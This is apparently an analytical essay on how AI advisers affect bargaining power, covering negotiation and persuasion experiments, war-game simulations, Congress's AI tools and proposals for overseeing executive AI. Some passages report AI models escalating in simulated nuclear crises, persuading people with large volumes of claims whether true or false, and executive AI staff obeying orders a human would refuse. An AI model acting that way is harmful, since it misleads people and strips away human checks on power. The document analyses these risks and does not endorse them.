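Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic of these experiments, because the participants traded their own belongings for money. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their AI agent should bargain. For a week the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system, and no human could step in. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

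Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel and didn't reveal until the end which one counted. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee was randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, with equal odds, so the results can't be due to Opus users owning nicer things or giving shrewder instructions.

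Opus did better on most measures. An employee completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice over the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so each advantage is about a fifth of the median price, or an eighth of the mean. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

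The price differences only shift money between buyers and sellers. The two estimated effects also nearly cancel. If they are additive, an item costs only 23 cents more when both sides use Opus than when both use Haiku, so upgrading everyone would barely change prices. It is less clear whether the extra deals increased the total gains from trade, because the agents were competing for the same goods and an Opus user's extra purchase may have been one that a Haiku user missed.

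Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was about a dollar and not statistically significant.

All 69 participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes both models. They traded household goods with colleagues, using money from their employer, and had little reason to cheat or hold out. The price estimates also rely on completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

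### Losses that the losers did not notice

Afterwards, the employees rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. The employees also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing what distinguished them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. With so few people, that split could easily occur whether employees had no preference overall or two thirds of them really preferred Opus.

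People tend to correct unequal advice when they can see that they are losing from it. A client who spots a bad contract changes lawyers, and a legislature that knows it is being outbargained can hire staff, demand documents or look for allies. People who think they got a fair deal do none of this, so the gap can persist. Anthropic's employees were in a good position to notice the gap because they saw four versions of their own results side by side, whereas a legislature that accepts a 12% cut never sees the 8% cut it might have obtained.

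But the employees may have been right to be content. Someone who pays $14 for a lamp she values at $25 has gained from the trade, even if a better agent would have paid $12. The ratings are also weak evidence about large losses, since a legislature would surely notice if the agency closed.

### Bargaining over a price alone

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied a larger range of models under artificial conditions. Nine models negotiated over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, and each model played both buyer and seller against all the others. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers treated each negotiation as zero-sum, so a stronger model could change how the surplus was divided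 but could increase it only by completing a sale that would otherwise have failed.

The stronger models got better prices in both roles, but the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the seller, the choice of buyer model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller model changed it by 14.9 points. Zhu and colleagues also compared mismatched pairs with a pair in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1. In the mismatched pairs, weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, while weaker buyers paid only about 2% more.

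One possible reason is that only the seller knew how far the price could fall, so a clumsy seller had more to give away. The experiment didn't test this, because the buyer never knew the cost. But if this explanation is right, the quality of an adviser matters most to the side with private information, which in the budget dispute is the president's office.

The weak models also made unprovoked mistakes. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. Some buying agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. On average, agents got smaller discounts when their users had more money.

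### Contracts that can create value

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), AI agents acting as a buyer and a supplier negotiate the size of an order, which determines how much the deal is worth, and the total payment, which divides that value between them. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 of these negotiations.

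More capable models produced a larger total surplus. The companies' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the maximum possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for their weakest models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for flagships.

But the flagships took longer, at 3.25 rounds of offers against 2.75. Each extra round cut a side's remaining gain by 10% to 60%, depending on how patient the researchers had made that side. After this deduction, the flagships got 65.3% of the best possible surplus and the weakest models 65.4%, averaged over all the patience settings. An adviser that searches patiently for a better budget deal may therefore be less useful in the last week before the agency closes.

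The division of the surplus followed a different pattern. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship created a lot of value, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it was the seller against other companies' flagships. Within one company's range, the stronger model got more. Against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2. But an office that buys the more capable of two models from different companies may still get the worse bargainer.

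The division depended mostly on a number in the instructions that gave the rate at which each side's gain shrank with delay. This number explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. An office can choose it freely, and can tell its agent to be more patient than the office really is. However, both agents in the experiment knew both numbers, whereas a legislature would have to convince the president that it can wait. Bargaining style hardly mattered in Project Deal, but a tone of voice is different from a stated rate of loss from delay. Liang and Xu also mention a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for 182,812 negotiations, and those instructions were again a central influence on results. Good instructions cost little, so this is one way a poorer office could catch up.

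### Reading the other side without exploiting it

If the president's adviser knows which legislators want a new hospital, it should be able to get more in return for one. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that AI negotiators often fail to use such knowledge to get a better deal. The AI agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. In some runs, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted.

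The agents' written reasoning shows that they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. They then tended to accommodate those priorities. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side knew them. When both sides were informed, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where 2 would mean that both got their ideal contract. The first price named predicted the final agreement much better than the two sides' real priorities did. A template that made the agents pair every concession with a demand also didn't help.

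This experiment varied what the agents knew but not how capable they were, using one model at a time (Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025). The weakness also concerns agents that bargain on their own. If an adviser gives the president's chief of staff an accurate list of what each legislator wants, she will know how to use it.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found a similar gap between what models know and how they act. In its test, TERMS-Bench, the opponent is a program that follows fixed rules, so any difference in results comes from the model being tested. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 price negotiations. Where a deal was possible, the surplus was the difference between the two sides' limits. A model could win a larger share of this fixed surplus or lose it by failing to agree. The table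 gives selected results.

| Negotiator | Share of the available surplus | Possible deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% |
| Rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance | 38.7% | 99.9% |
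| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% |

Almost every recent model closes nearly every possible deal, but their shares of the surplus differ widely. Newer or more expensive models do not always get more. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download, matched the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An office with little money could therefore have a very good bargainer if it avoided old, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than a simple rule.

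All thirteen models got less of the surplus when the opponent's messages contained genuine clues about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. In another test, they gave the models the exact odds on the opponent's hidden situation, but this closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible strategy for Claude Opus 4.7. With real Amazon price histories, the ranking stayed much the same, but the stronger models tended to gain and the weaker ones to lose.

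*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that better models do not negotiate better. But it tested only four small OpenAI models, so the results from TERMS-Bench should count for more. The paper's comparison with people is more useful. In a simulated house sale, the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. Pairs of humans typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 difference. The models also rarely responded sensibly to information about leverage, such as one side having a good alternative or little time.

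### Persuading the undecided

The president and the legislature also need to win over people outside their negotiations, such as voters and undecided members. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, the University of Oxford and others. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved these ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

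| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research; chose the topics | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
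| AI models | Instructions to give information | About 13 |

No individual human did better than the average AI, probably because the AI produced much more text. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

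In one test, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This decay hardly matters for a budget vote next week, but a lasting change in public opinion would need repeated conversations.

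This study compares AI with people rather than strong AI with weak AI, so it measures the effect of having AI at all. AI's advantage came from producing more text faster, which suggests that quantity also matters. When two campaigns compete for the same votes, persuasion only changes how those votes are split. The total benefit could still grow if voters end up better informed, but that depends on accuracy, which varied widely between models.

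Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways such AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns, companies and states might get the best systems. Or every side might get them, which would give power to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Equal access would not solve the second problem. The researchers also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In any of these cases, people would have to agree to talk to the AI. The study's participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that much time, and legislators would probably be even less willing.

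### Simulated nuclear crises

War games resemble strategy more than sales do, because the players can threaten and bluff. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear launch.

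Claude Sonnet 4 won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 3 Flash won 33%. But the ranking depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games without a deadline and only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. When the two played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. These are very few games, but they suggest that an adviser's record without a deadline may not predict its performance under time pressure. A budget dispute has a hard deadline, so the adviser that serves the president's staff best in March could be the wrong choice in late September, as the deadline nears.

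Every game had a winner, so better play changed who came out ahead. But the two sides often failed to avoid a war, which would have benefited both. No model ever chose to accommodate the rival or withdraw, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were much more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and were highly sensitive to the wording of the scenario. It is unclear how far these results apply to real advice, because the models faced no consequences and no human reviewed their choices. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only when researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

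### Equal access in Kenya

Most of these experiments compare AI systems with each other or with people. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) instead examines who gained when everyone in the treatment group had the same AI system. In a five-month field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, then compared revenues and profits.

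In a trial by Otis and colleagues, an AI assistant made no detectable difference to owners' results on average. But owners who had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

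This trial is the best available evidence that equal access can widen a gap. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, still reports no detectable average effect. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School later asked whether someone who picks the wrong one of five AI suggestions is better off than with no AI. The struggling owners seem not to have been. However, a comparison between subgroups is weaker evidence than the trial's average result, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model might flag a plan that doesn't suit a particular shop, in which case struggling owners would need less judgement.

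In the budget dispute, an adviser might suggest to both sides that they leak a damaging report, delay the vote or offer a compromise. Each could be a good idea or a terrible one, depending on facts about people that the adviser doesn't know. The president's experienced staff would probably choose better than a new committee chair with two aides, even if both offices used the same adviser.

### Where AI helped weaker performers most

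But there is also good evidence that AI can narrow the gaps between people. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, raised quality by 18%, and reduced the differences between workers, because the weaker writers gained the most. These were well-defined tasks such as drafting a press release, where a person can use the AI system's answer almost as it stands. Choosing a strategy for a business demands more judgement. Evidence from a university debating competition, a setting closer to politics, points towards wider gaps (Roldan 2024, *When GenAI Increases Inequality*).

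Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that AI helps beginners. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examines registration records for more than 12.8 million new Chinese firms. The number of new firms rose substantially after the launch of ChatGPT, and small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. But the rise was concentrated in regions that already had strong AI skills, so AI may have helped individuals with few resources while widening the gap between regions. Because the data are observational, other changes at the time may explain part of the pattern. Starting a firm also does not mean succeeding with it, and *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) describes a growing divergence between the number of new ventures and their quality.

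A legislature could benefit in the same way as the weaker writers. With an AI adviser, an aide who has never read a set of accounts could competently summarize an agency's spending within hours. The adviser would help the aide less with deciding what to offer an undecided member.

### From prices to politics

The finding that losses go unnoticed probably applies to politics, perhaps even more strongly than to flea markets. Anyone can look up a rough market price for a second-hand bike, but nobody can look up what a vote on an environmental agency is worth. An office that relies on a very weak model may also accept deals that damage it, but it can largely avoid this at little expense by using a mid-range model, since those now almost never accept such deals. A high general ranking or a high price doesn't guarantee that a model will bargain well for a given side under a given deadline.

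Other results depend on conditions that don't hold in politics. In most of these negotiations, neither side got anything without a deal, so both had the same reason to settle. In the budget dispute, the agency closes if there is no deal, and the president may like that outcome. The agents could also commit their users without asking, whereas a budget deal has to pass a vote, which gives legislators time to catch a bad bargain if they can recognise one. The buyers and sellers were mostly strangers who met once, while the president and the legislature negotiate every year and remember who broke a promise.

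The largest difference is that none of these experiments let a winner change the next contest. An employee who got $2.68 more for a lamp gained no extra say over the rest of the market, but a president who wins the budget dispute may be able to replace the agency's head, end its reports to the legislature and start next year's talks knowing more than the other side.

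## Executives and legislatures

The most developed argument that AI will shift the balance of power between presidents and legislatures comes from the United States. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) start from the hypothesis that, unless lawmakers take specific steps to prevent it, further progress in AI will strengthen the executive branch (the president and the agencies under him) at the expense of Congress and the courts. They concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive, and they expect government to keep adopting software more slowly than private firms do.

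AI may strengthen executives more than legislatures, mainly because it is easier to control from one place than people are. A government can own data centres and model weights, but the skills of a human workforce are spread across millions of people. An office that can settle on one goal will make the most of such a technology. Agreeing on a goal is easier for a president than for Congress, whose members disagree and often put their party before their institution. The executive also has more jobs to do, and so more uses for AI. Fast-moving threats could give presidents more occasions to invoke emergency powers, and official secrecy could hide AI systems that outsiders would struggle to understand even if they were public. AI staff might also carry out orders that a human official would refuse, and they would not leak to the press.

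Only some of these reasons concern advice. One way to separate them is to ask whether each would still apply if the legislature had an equally good AI adviser.

| Advantage for the president | Would an equally good adviser protect the legislature? |
|---|---|
| Tailored persuasion of voters and legislators | Largely |
| Emergency powers after a sudden threat | Partly, if the legislature can assess the threat itself |
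| One office with one goal | Partly, because members still have to agree |
| Files that only the agencies hold | No, unless the legislature can get the files |
| AI staff who never refuse an order | No |
| AI staff who never leak | No |

The last two rows describe AI systems that replace officials. A president with obedient machines could do great harm even with bad advice and a poor strategy. Leaks matter for advice too, because they are one way a legislature learns what the executive knows. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the Pentagon Papers and the Snowden disclosures, both leaked by insiders. If a president consults a machine instead of his aides, fewer people know what he asked, and nobody is likely to resign over the answer. But a chatbot can keep a written log, while a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. A legislature with a right to see that log could be better informed than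 before.

### Max Weber on officials and secrets

In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials draw power from two kinds of knowledge. One is expertise, which comes from training, such as knowing how to audit an agency. The other is official information, which comes only with the post, such as what the agency's unpublished accounts contain. Weber thought that officials shielded themselves from control by declaring this information secret. The German parliament of his day had no right to investigate the administration, which he said condemned its members to amateurism. He wanted parliamentary committees that could question officials under oath, and a right for a minority of members to demand them.

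AI advisers make expertise easier to get, but they do much less to improve access to official information. If Weber was right that officials draw power from both, a legislature's right to documents will matter more as its AI advisers improve.

His argument also complicates the hypothesis about presidents, because officials know more than the politicians who command them, including the president. An AI adviser that read every file in the environmental agency and answered only to the president would make the president less dependent on officials, so power might shift from them to the president before the legislature lost any. O'Keefe and colleagues, who cite Weber, count the partial independence of officials among the checks on a president. In the budget dispute, the agency's accountants know about the unspent reserve and may mention it to a friendly legislator. A president who can do the calculations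 without the accountants can exclude them from the discussions.

### The tools Congress allows

American legislators already have AI systems, though mostly simple ones. Under a memo that 404 Media published in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, every Senate employee gets Microsoft's Copilot Chat and one free licence for either Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. Copilot can use only what a user puts into the prompt, not the Senate's drives, email or shared folders. In September, NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reported that the sergeant at arms, who oversees the Senate's cybersecurity, had not authorised any AI agents. So an aide can paste in a report about the environmental agency, but cannot have several hundred copies of an AI system read everything the committee holds in one night.

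One reason for the caution is that agents with access to files could expose confidential Senate data. But Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that the sergeant at arms also has an incentive to slow most things down, to avoid blame if something goes wrong. At least one office uses AI more ambitiously. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who complained about the Senate's rules, said his office uses an AI "staffer" called Albert for research. His office did not tell NPR whether Albert complies with the rules.

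The House has looser rules. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that staff may use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and that the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, about half of which are in use. Staff may not enter constituents' personal information, let AI make personnel decisions or use it to finalise legislation. Nobody the newspaper asked knew of either chamber punishing a staffer for breaking its rules, and most of the staff it interviewed did not know what the rules were.

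Most of this use is drafting and sorting mail. Some comes closer to strategy, as when a subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. But the House's main tool, its version of Copilot, refuses to criticise parties or politicians, so it would be little help in planning a campaign against the president's cut. People familiar with House operations told the Post that the House adopted AI so quickly partly because it could not oversee the executive well without keeping pace with it.

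The closest thing to an AI strategic adviser known in Congress monitored the legislature's own members. Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* reports that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, used Claude to build a program called Caucus Pulse. The aide gave it tens of thousands of posts by Democratic legislators to track what different factions were saying. Jeffries's office called it a short-lived personal experiment that used no official resources, and said he had not known about it. Even so, the program shows that one aide can build such a tool from public data. It also shows that a legislature's leaders may want an adviser to manage their own side before they use it against the president.

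### Expert staff and the training proposal

In a dispute over whether the president's savings are real, Congress relies less on chatbots than on its own expert agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposals would cost. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, its director, Swagel, asked for $76.3 million for the 2027 financial year, including 85% for pay and benefits and about $8.9 million for all information technology.

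The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which researches policy questions for members of both parties, tested six language models over two years and had them write 3,000 summaries of bills, according to Legis1, a news outlet that covers Congress. At a hearing in June, its director, Karen Donfried, said that fewer than 3% met the service's standards, according to FedScoop (2026). She asked for another $1.6 million a year to pay for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and developers. In March the Library of Congress, which houses CRS, had requested $5.4 million for an AI platform to serve both CRS and the Library's collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

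Aubrey Wilson (2026) criticizes that request in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff to use AI. She noted that the acting Librarian had said CRS could not tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. No current system can meet that standard, so in her view an expensive platform would sit unused while the commercial market advanced. The 3% pass rate supports her in one respect, because it probably reflects very strict standards and some outdated models as well as real errors. But CRS has good reason to be strict. Either party could use one invented citation to dismiss its analysis, and an AI adviser that neither party trusts would not help settle what the president's plan would save.

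Wilson proposes spending on people instead. Her Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, would be an independent, nonpartisan House office, starting with a $1 million budget and six staff. It would run training, hold office hours and write practical guides for members' offices and committees. She also asks for $650,000 so that eight support agencies can compare AI tools, and $500,000 to speed up the House's security reviews, which can take more than a year even when the risk is small. The package costs $2.15 million, less than half of the Library's request.

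C-TECH would improve Congress's ability to use advisers more than the quality of the advisers. That seems a sensible priority when half of the licences go unused and, as Wilson reports from her own training sessions, staff feel behind and unsure of what they are allowed to do. Her organisation provides training, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Six trainers also can't give a committee access to an agency's accounts.

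Some legislatures have built their own tools. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three in July 2025, which answer questions about legislation, help members draft amendments and tell the public about members' work. Congress mostly rents its tools from companies it is supposed to regulate. The Italian tools don't forecast votes or plan negotiations, but giving every member help with drafting amendments benefits the opposition. In a parliamentary system the opposition needs that help most, because the majority usually supports the government and the main contest is between the government and the opposition.

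### How the executive uses AI

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times the 2023 total. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses in each of the last three years. Large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) averaged 211 uses each, and small ones averaged five.

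This fits the claim that the executive has more tasks to give to AI, but not the idea that the president has one well-coordinated system. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Brookings found that agencies lack AI specialists, avoid risk and struggle with procurement, much as Congress does. Uneven adoption can also shift power within the executive. For example, an environmental agency with a handful of AI tools may be less able to defend its budget than the president's budget staff are to argue for cutting it.

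The inventories contain very little about strategic advice. Typical entries concern benefits, health care, law enforcement and office work. Agencies report their own uses, and clearer instructions explain some of the inventories' growth. Agencies also leave out what they cannot disclose, which would most likely include any advice on defeating the president's opponents. Congress cannot rely on the inventories for oversight either, because agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use.

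The best-known case of a president consulting an AI adviser involved an ordinary commercial product. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) recounts reports that President Donald Trump spent hours using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would welcome it. American forces seized Maduro weeks later, but no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the decision to seize him.

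Any legislator could have asked Grok the same question as the president, but legislators did not know he was asking it. They would have learned far more from the question than from the answer. In late October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, requested a closed-door briefing. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wanted to know about record-keeping, contracts with AI companies and access to the data, among other things. They argued that the law on presidential records covers both the questions and the answers. A White House official said that the administration preserves every record the law requires. The line is less clear for federal agencies, because each agency decides when an employee's use of a chatbot counts as official business rather than personal convenience.

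Raskin and Garcia could only ask, because their party was in the minority and committee chairs control subpoenas. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry under Article 44 of the constitution, much as Weber had wanted. In the United States, Democrats will chair the committees from January, because they won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), expects the new majorities to investigate, fund, delay and decline, but not to change AI policy without the president's signature, because they are far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. The election will probably do more to help Congress learn about the president's AI advisers than any chatbot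 licence could.

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Because the role is official, the public knows that the adviser exists, whereas Congress learned about the president's use of Grok from press reports. But outsiders can't see what the system recommends. The country's Federal National Council is consultative, and the rulers appoint half of its forty members, so this example is weak evidence of how a formal adviser would affect a legislature with real power.

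### What legislatures could gain

Cheap AI analysis may help a legislature short of staff more than an executive that already employs thousands of analysts, which would raise the legislature's chance of winning in the contest model. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. Without AI she would often have no analyst, so even a mediocre one can help. Congress has more staff, but its members have introduced more than 15,000 bills in the current session, according to Legis1, and no office can read them all.

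If AI made expertise cheap, Congress might also gain authority. Courts and legislators have traditionally deferred to the executive partly because it has the experts. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether that reason would still hold if AI gave the other branches comparable expertise. In the budget dispute, the president could no longer answer a committee's doubts about the savings by saying that only the budget office understands the figures.

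However, more analysis helps only an institution that can absorb it. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, argues in a policy brief that Congress has lost much of its capacity to recognise, absorb and use outside knowledge, and proposes a new Congressional Futures Office to restore it. Marci Harris, head of the POPVOX Foundation, wants Congress to use AI, but also to restore funding for its expert agencies and hire more specialists. If they are right, an institution that gets a cheap AI adviser but lacks the staff to question it will mainly end up with more unread memos.

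Congress could also build oversight into the executive's own AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether these systems could send committees real-time updates, comply with subpoenas automatically or report suspected abuses to Congress, and whether other AI systems could audit them without revealing secrets. In the budget dispute, the agency's accounting system might notify the relevant committee as soon as the unspent reserve appeared. So far, these are only research questions.

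Cullen O'Keefe, one of the three scholars, makes a more detailed proposal in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). Congress would first ban AI by default from a few dangerous areas of government. To use an AI system there, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and its test results. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting only that system. The law could require regular reports, perhaps from other AI systems, and could cancel the permission if the executive broke its terms. A new research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, would help members judge each request without relying on the executive's experts.

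The proposal barely covers strategic advice. O'Keefe's candidate areas are criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions, so the proposal would not cover a president's budget adviser. Congress would find it hard to extend it to that adviser, because presidents have long claimed a right to confidential advice. The claim has some merit, since few people ask frank questions in front of their opponents. A workable rule might require the executive to report the facts its adviser uses, such as the agency's accounts, but not the adviser's recommendations.

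Any reporting system would also depend on whoever sets it up. The executive could report so much that nobody reads it, or move delicate questions to a chatbot that the rules don't cover. A president who expects to lose from the law can veto it. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and polarised, and that new resources are unlikely to spur it to act, but argues that automating the executive without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous.

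Courts need strategic advice less than legislatures do, because judges rule on disputes instead of bargaining over them, and they can order the parties to produce documents. In March 2026, for example, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction (a temporary order) in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The greater danger for courts is that AI could let agencies complete an unlawful action before a judge can block it, as O'Keefe and colleagues warn, and winning compensation from the federal government afterwards is difficult. They ask whether executive AI systems could obey court orders automatically, and which AI tools would help judges keep up without compromising other judicial values.

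### When both sides use the same model

If a law gave the president's office and the legislature the same model, computing budget and access to the agency's accounts, the president would lose the advantage of the hidden reserve. Differences that come from how the two institutions are structured would remain.

The president's staff can give their adviser a simple instruction, such as "find the largest cut that keeps the agency open". The legislature can't do the same because its members disagree. Some want to protect the inspectors, some would trade the whole agency for a hospital, and some support the cut. An adviser can look for a compromise, but the members still have to decide whose aims count.

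Good advice to each member can even defeat the legislature as a whole. Imagine a legislature of 100 members, of whom 55 oppose the cut. The president needs 51 votes and has 45, so he offers a hospital to the first six opponents who change sides. One opponent values the agency five times as much as a hospital in her district. Her adviser estimates a 10% chance that hers would be the deciding sixth vote. By accepting, she gains one hospital and risks, on average, a loss worth half a hospital. If she refuses, another member may take her place anyway. Her adviser correctly tells her to accept, and so do the advisers of her colleagues. The cut passes by 51 votes to 49, and all 55 opponents are worse off than if they had held together, including the six who got hospitals. (The numbers are invented.)

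The president has less of this problem because he can dismiss an aide who makes a separate deal. In a legislature, party leaders could put the six hospitals into their own budget bill or threaten to take committee seats away from members who change sides, and an advisory program like Caucus Pulse could warn them early about who is wavering. But this would strengthen party leaders over ordinary members, so a legislature might keep its power against the president by concentrating that power in its leaders.

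The same model will also tend to have more information about the legislators than about the president. Hundreds of members vote, give speeches and post on social media, and these records help an adviser predict what each member will accept. The president's intentions may be known only within one office. Both sides can ask the model what it would advise the other to do, but the president's staff can give it much more useful information about the other side.

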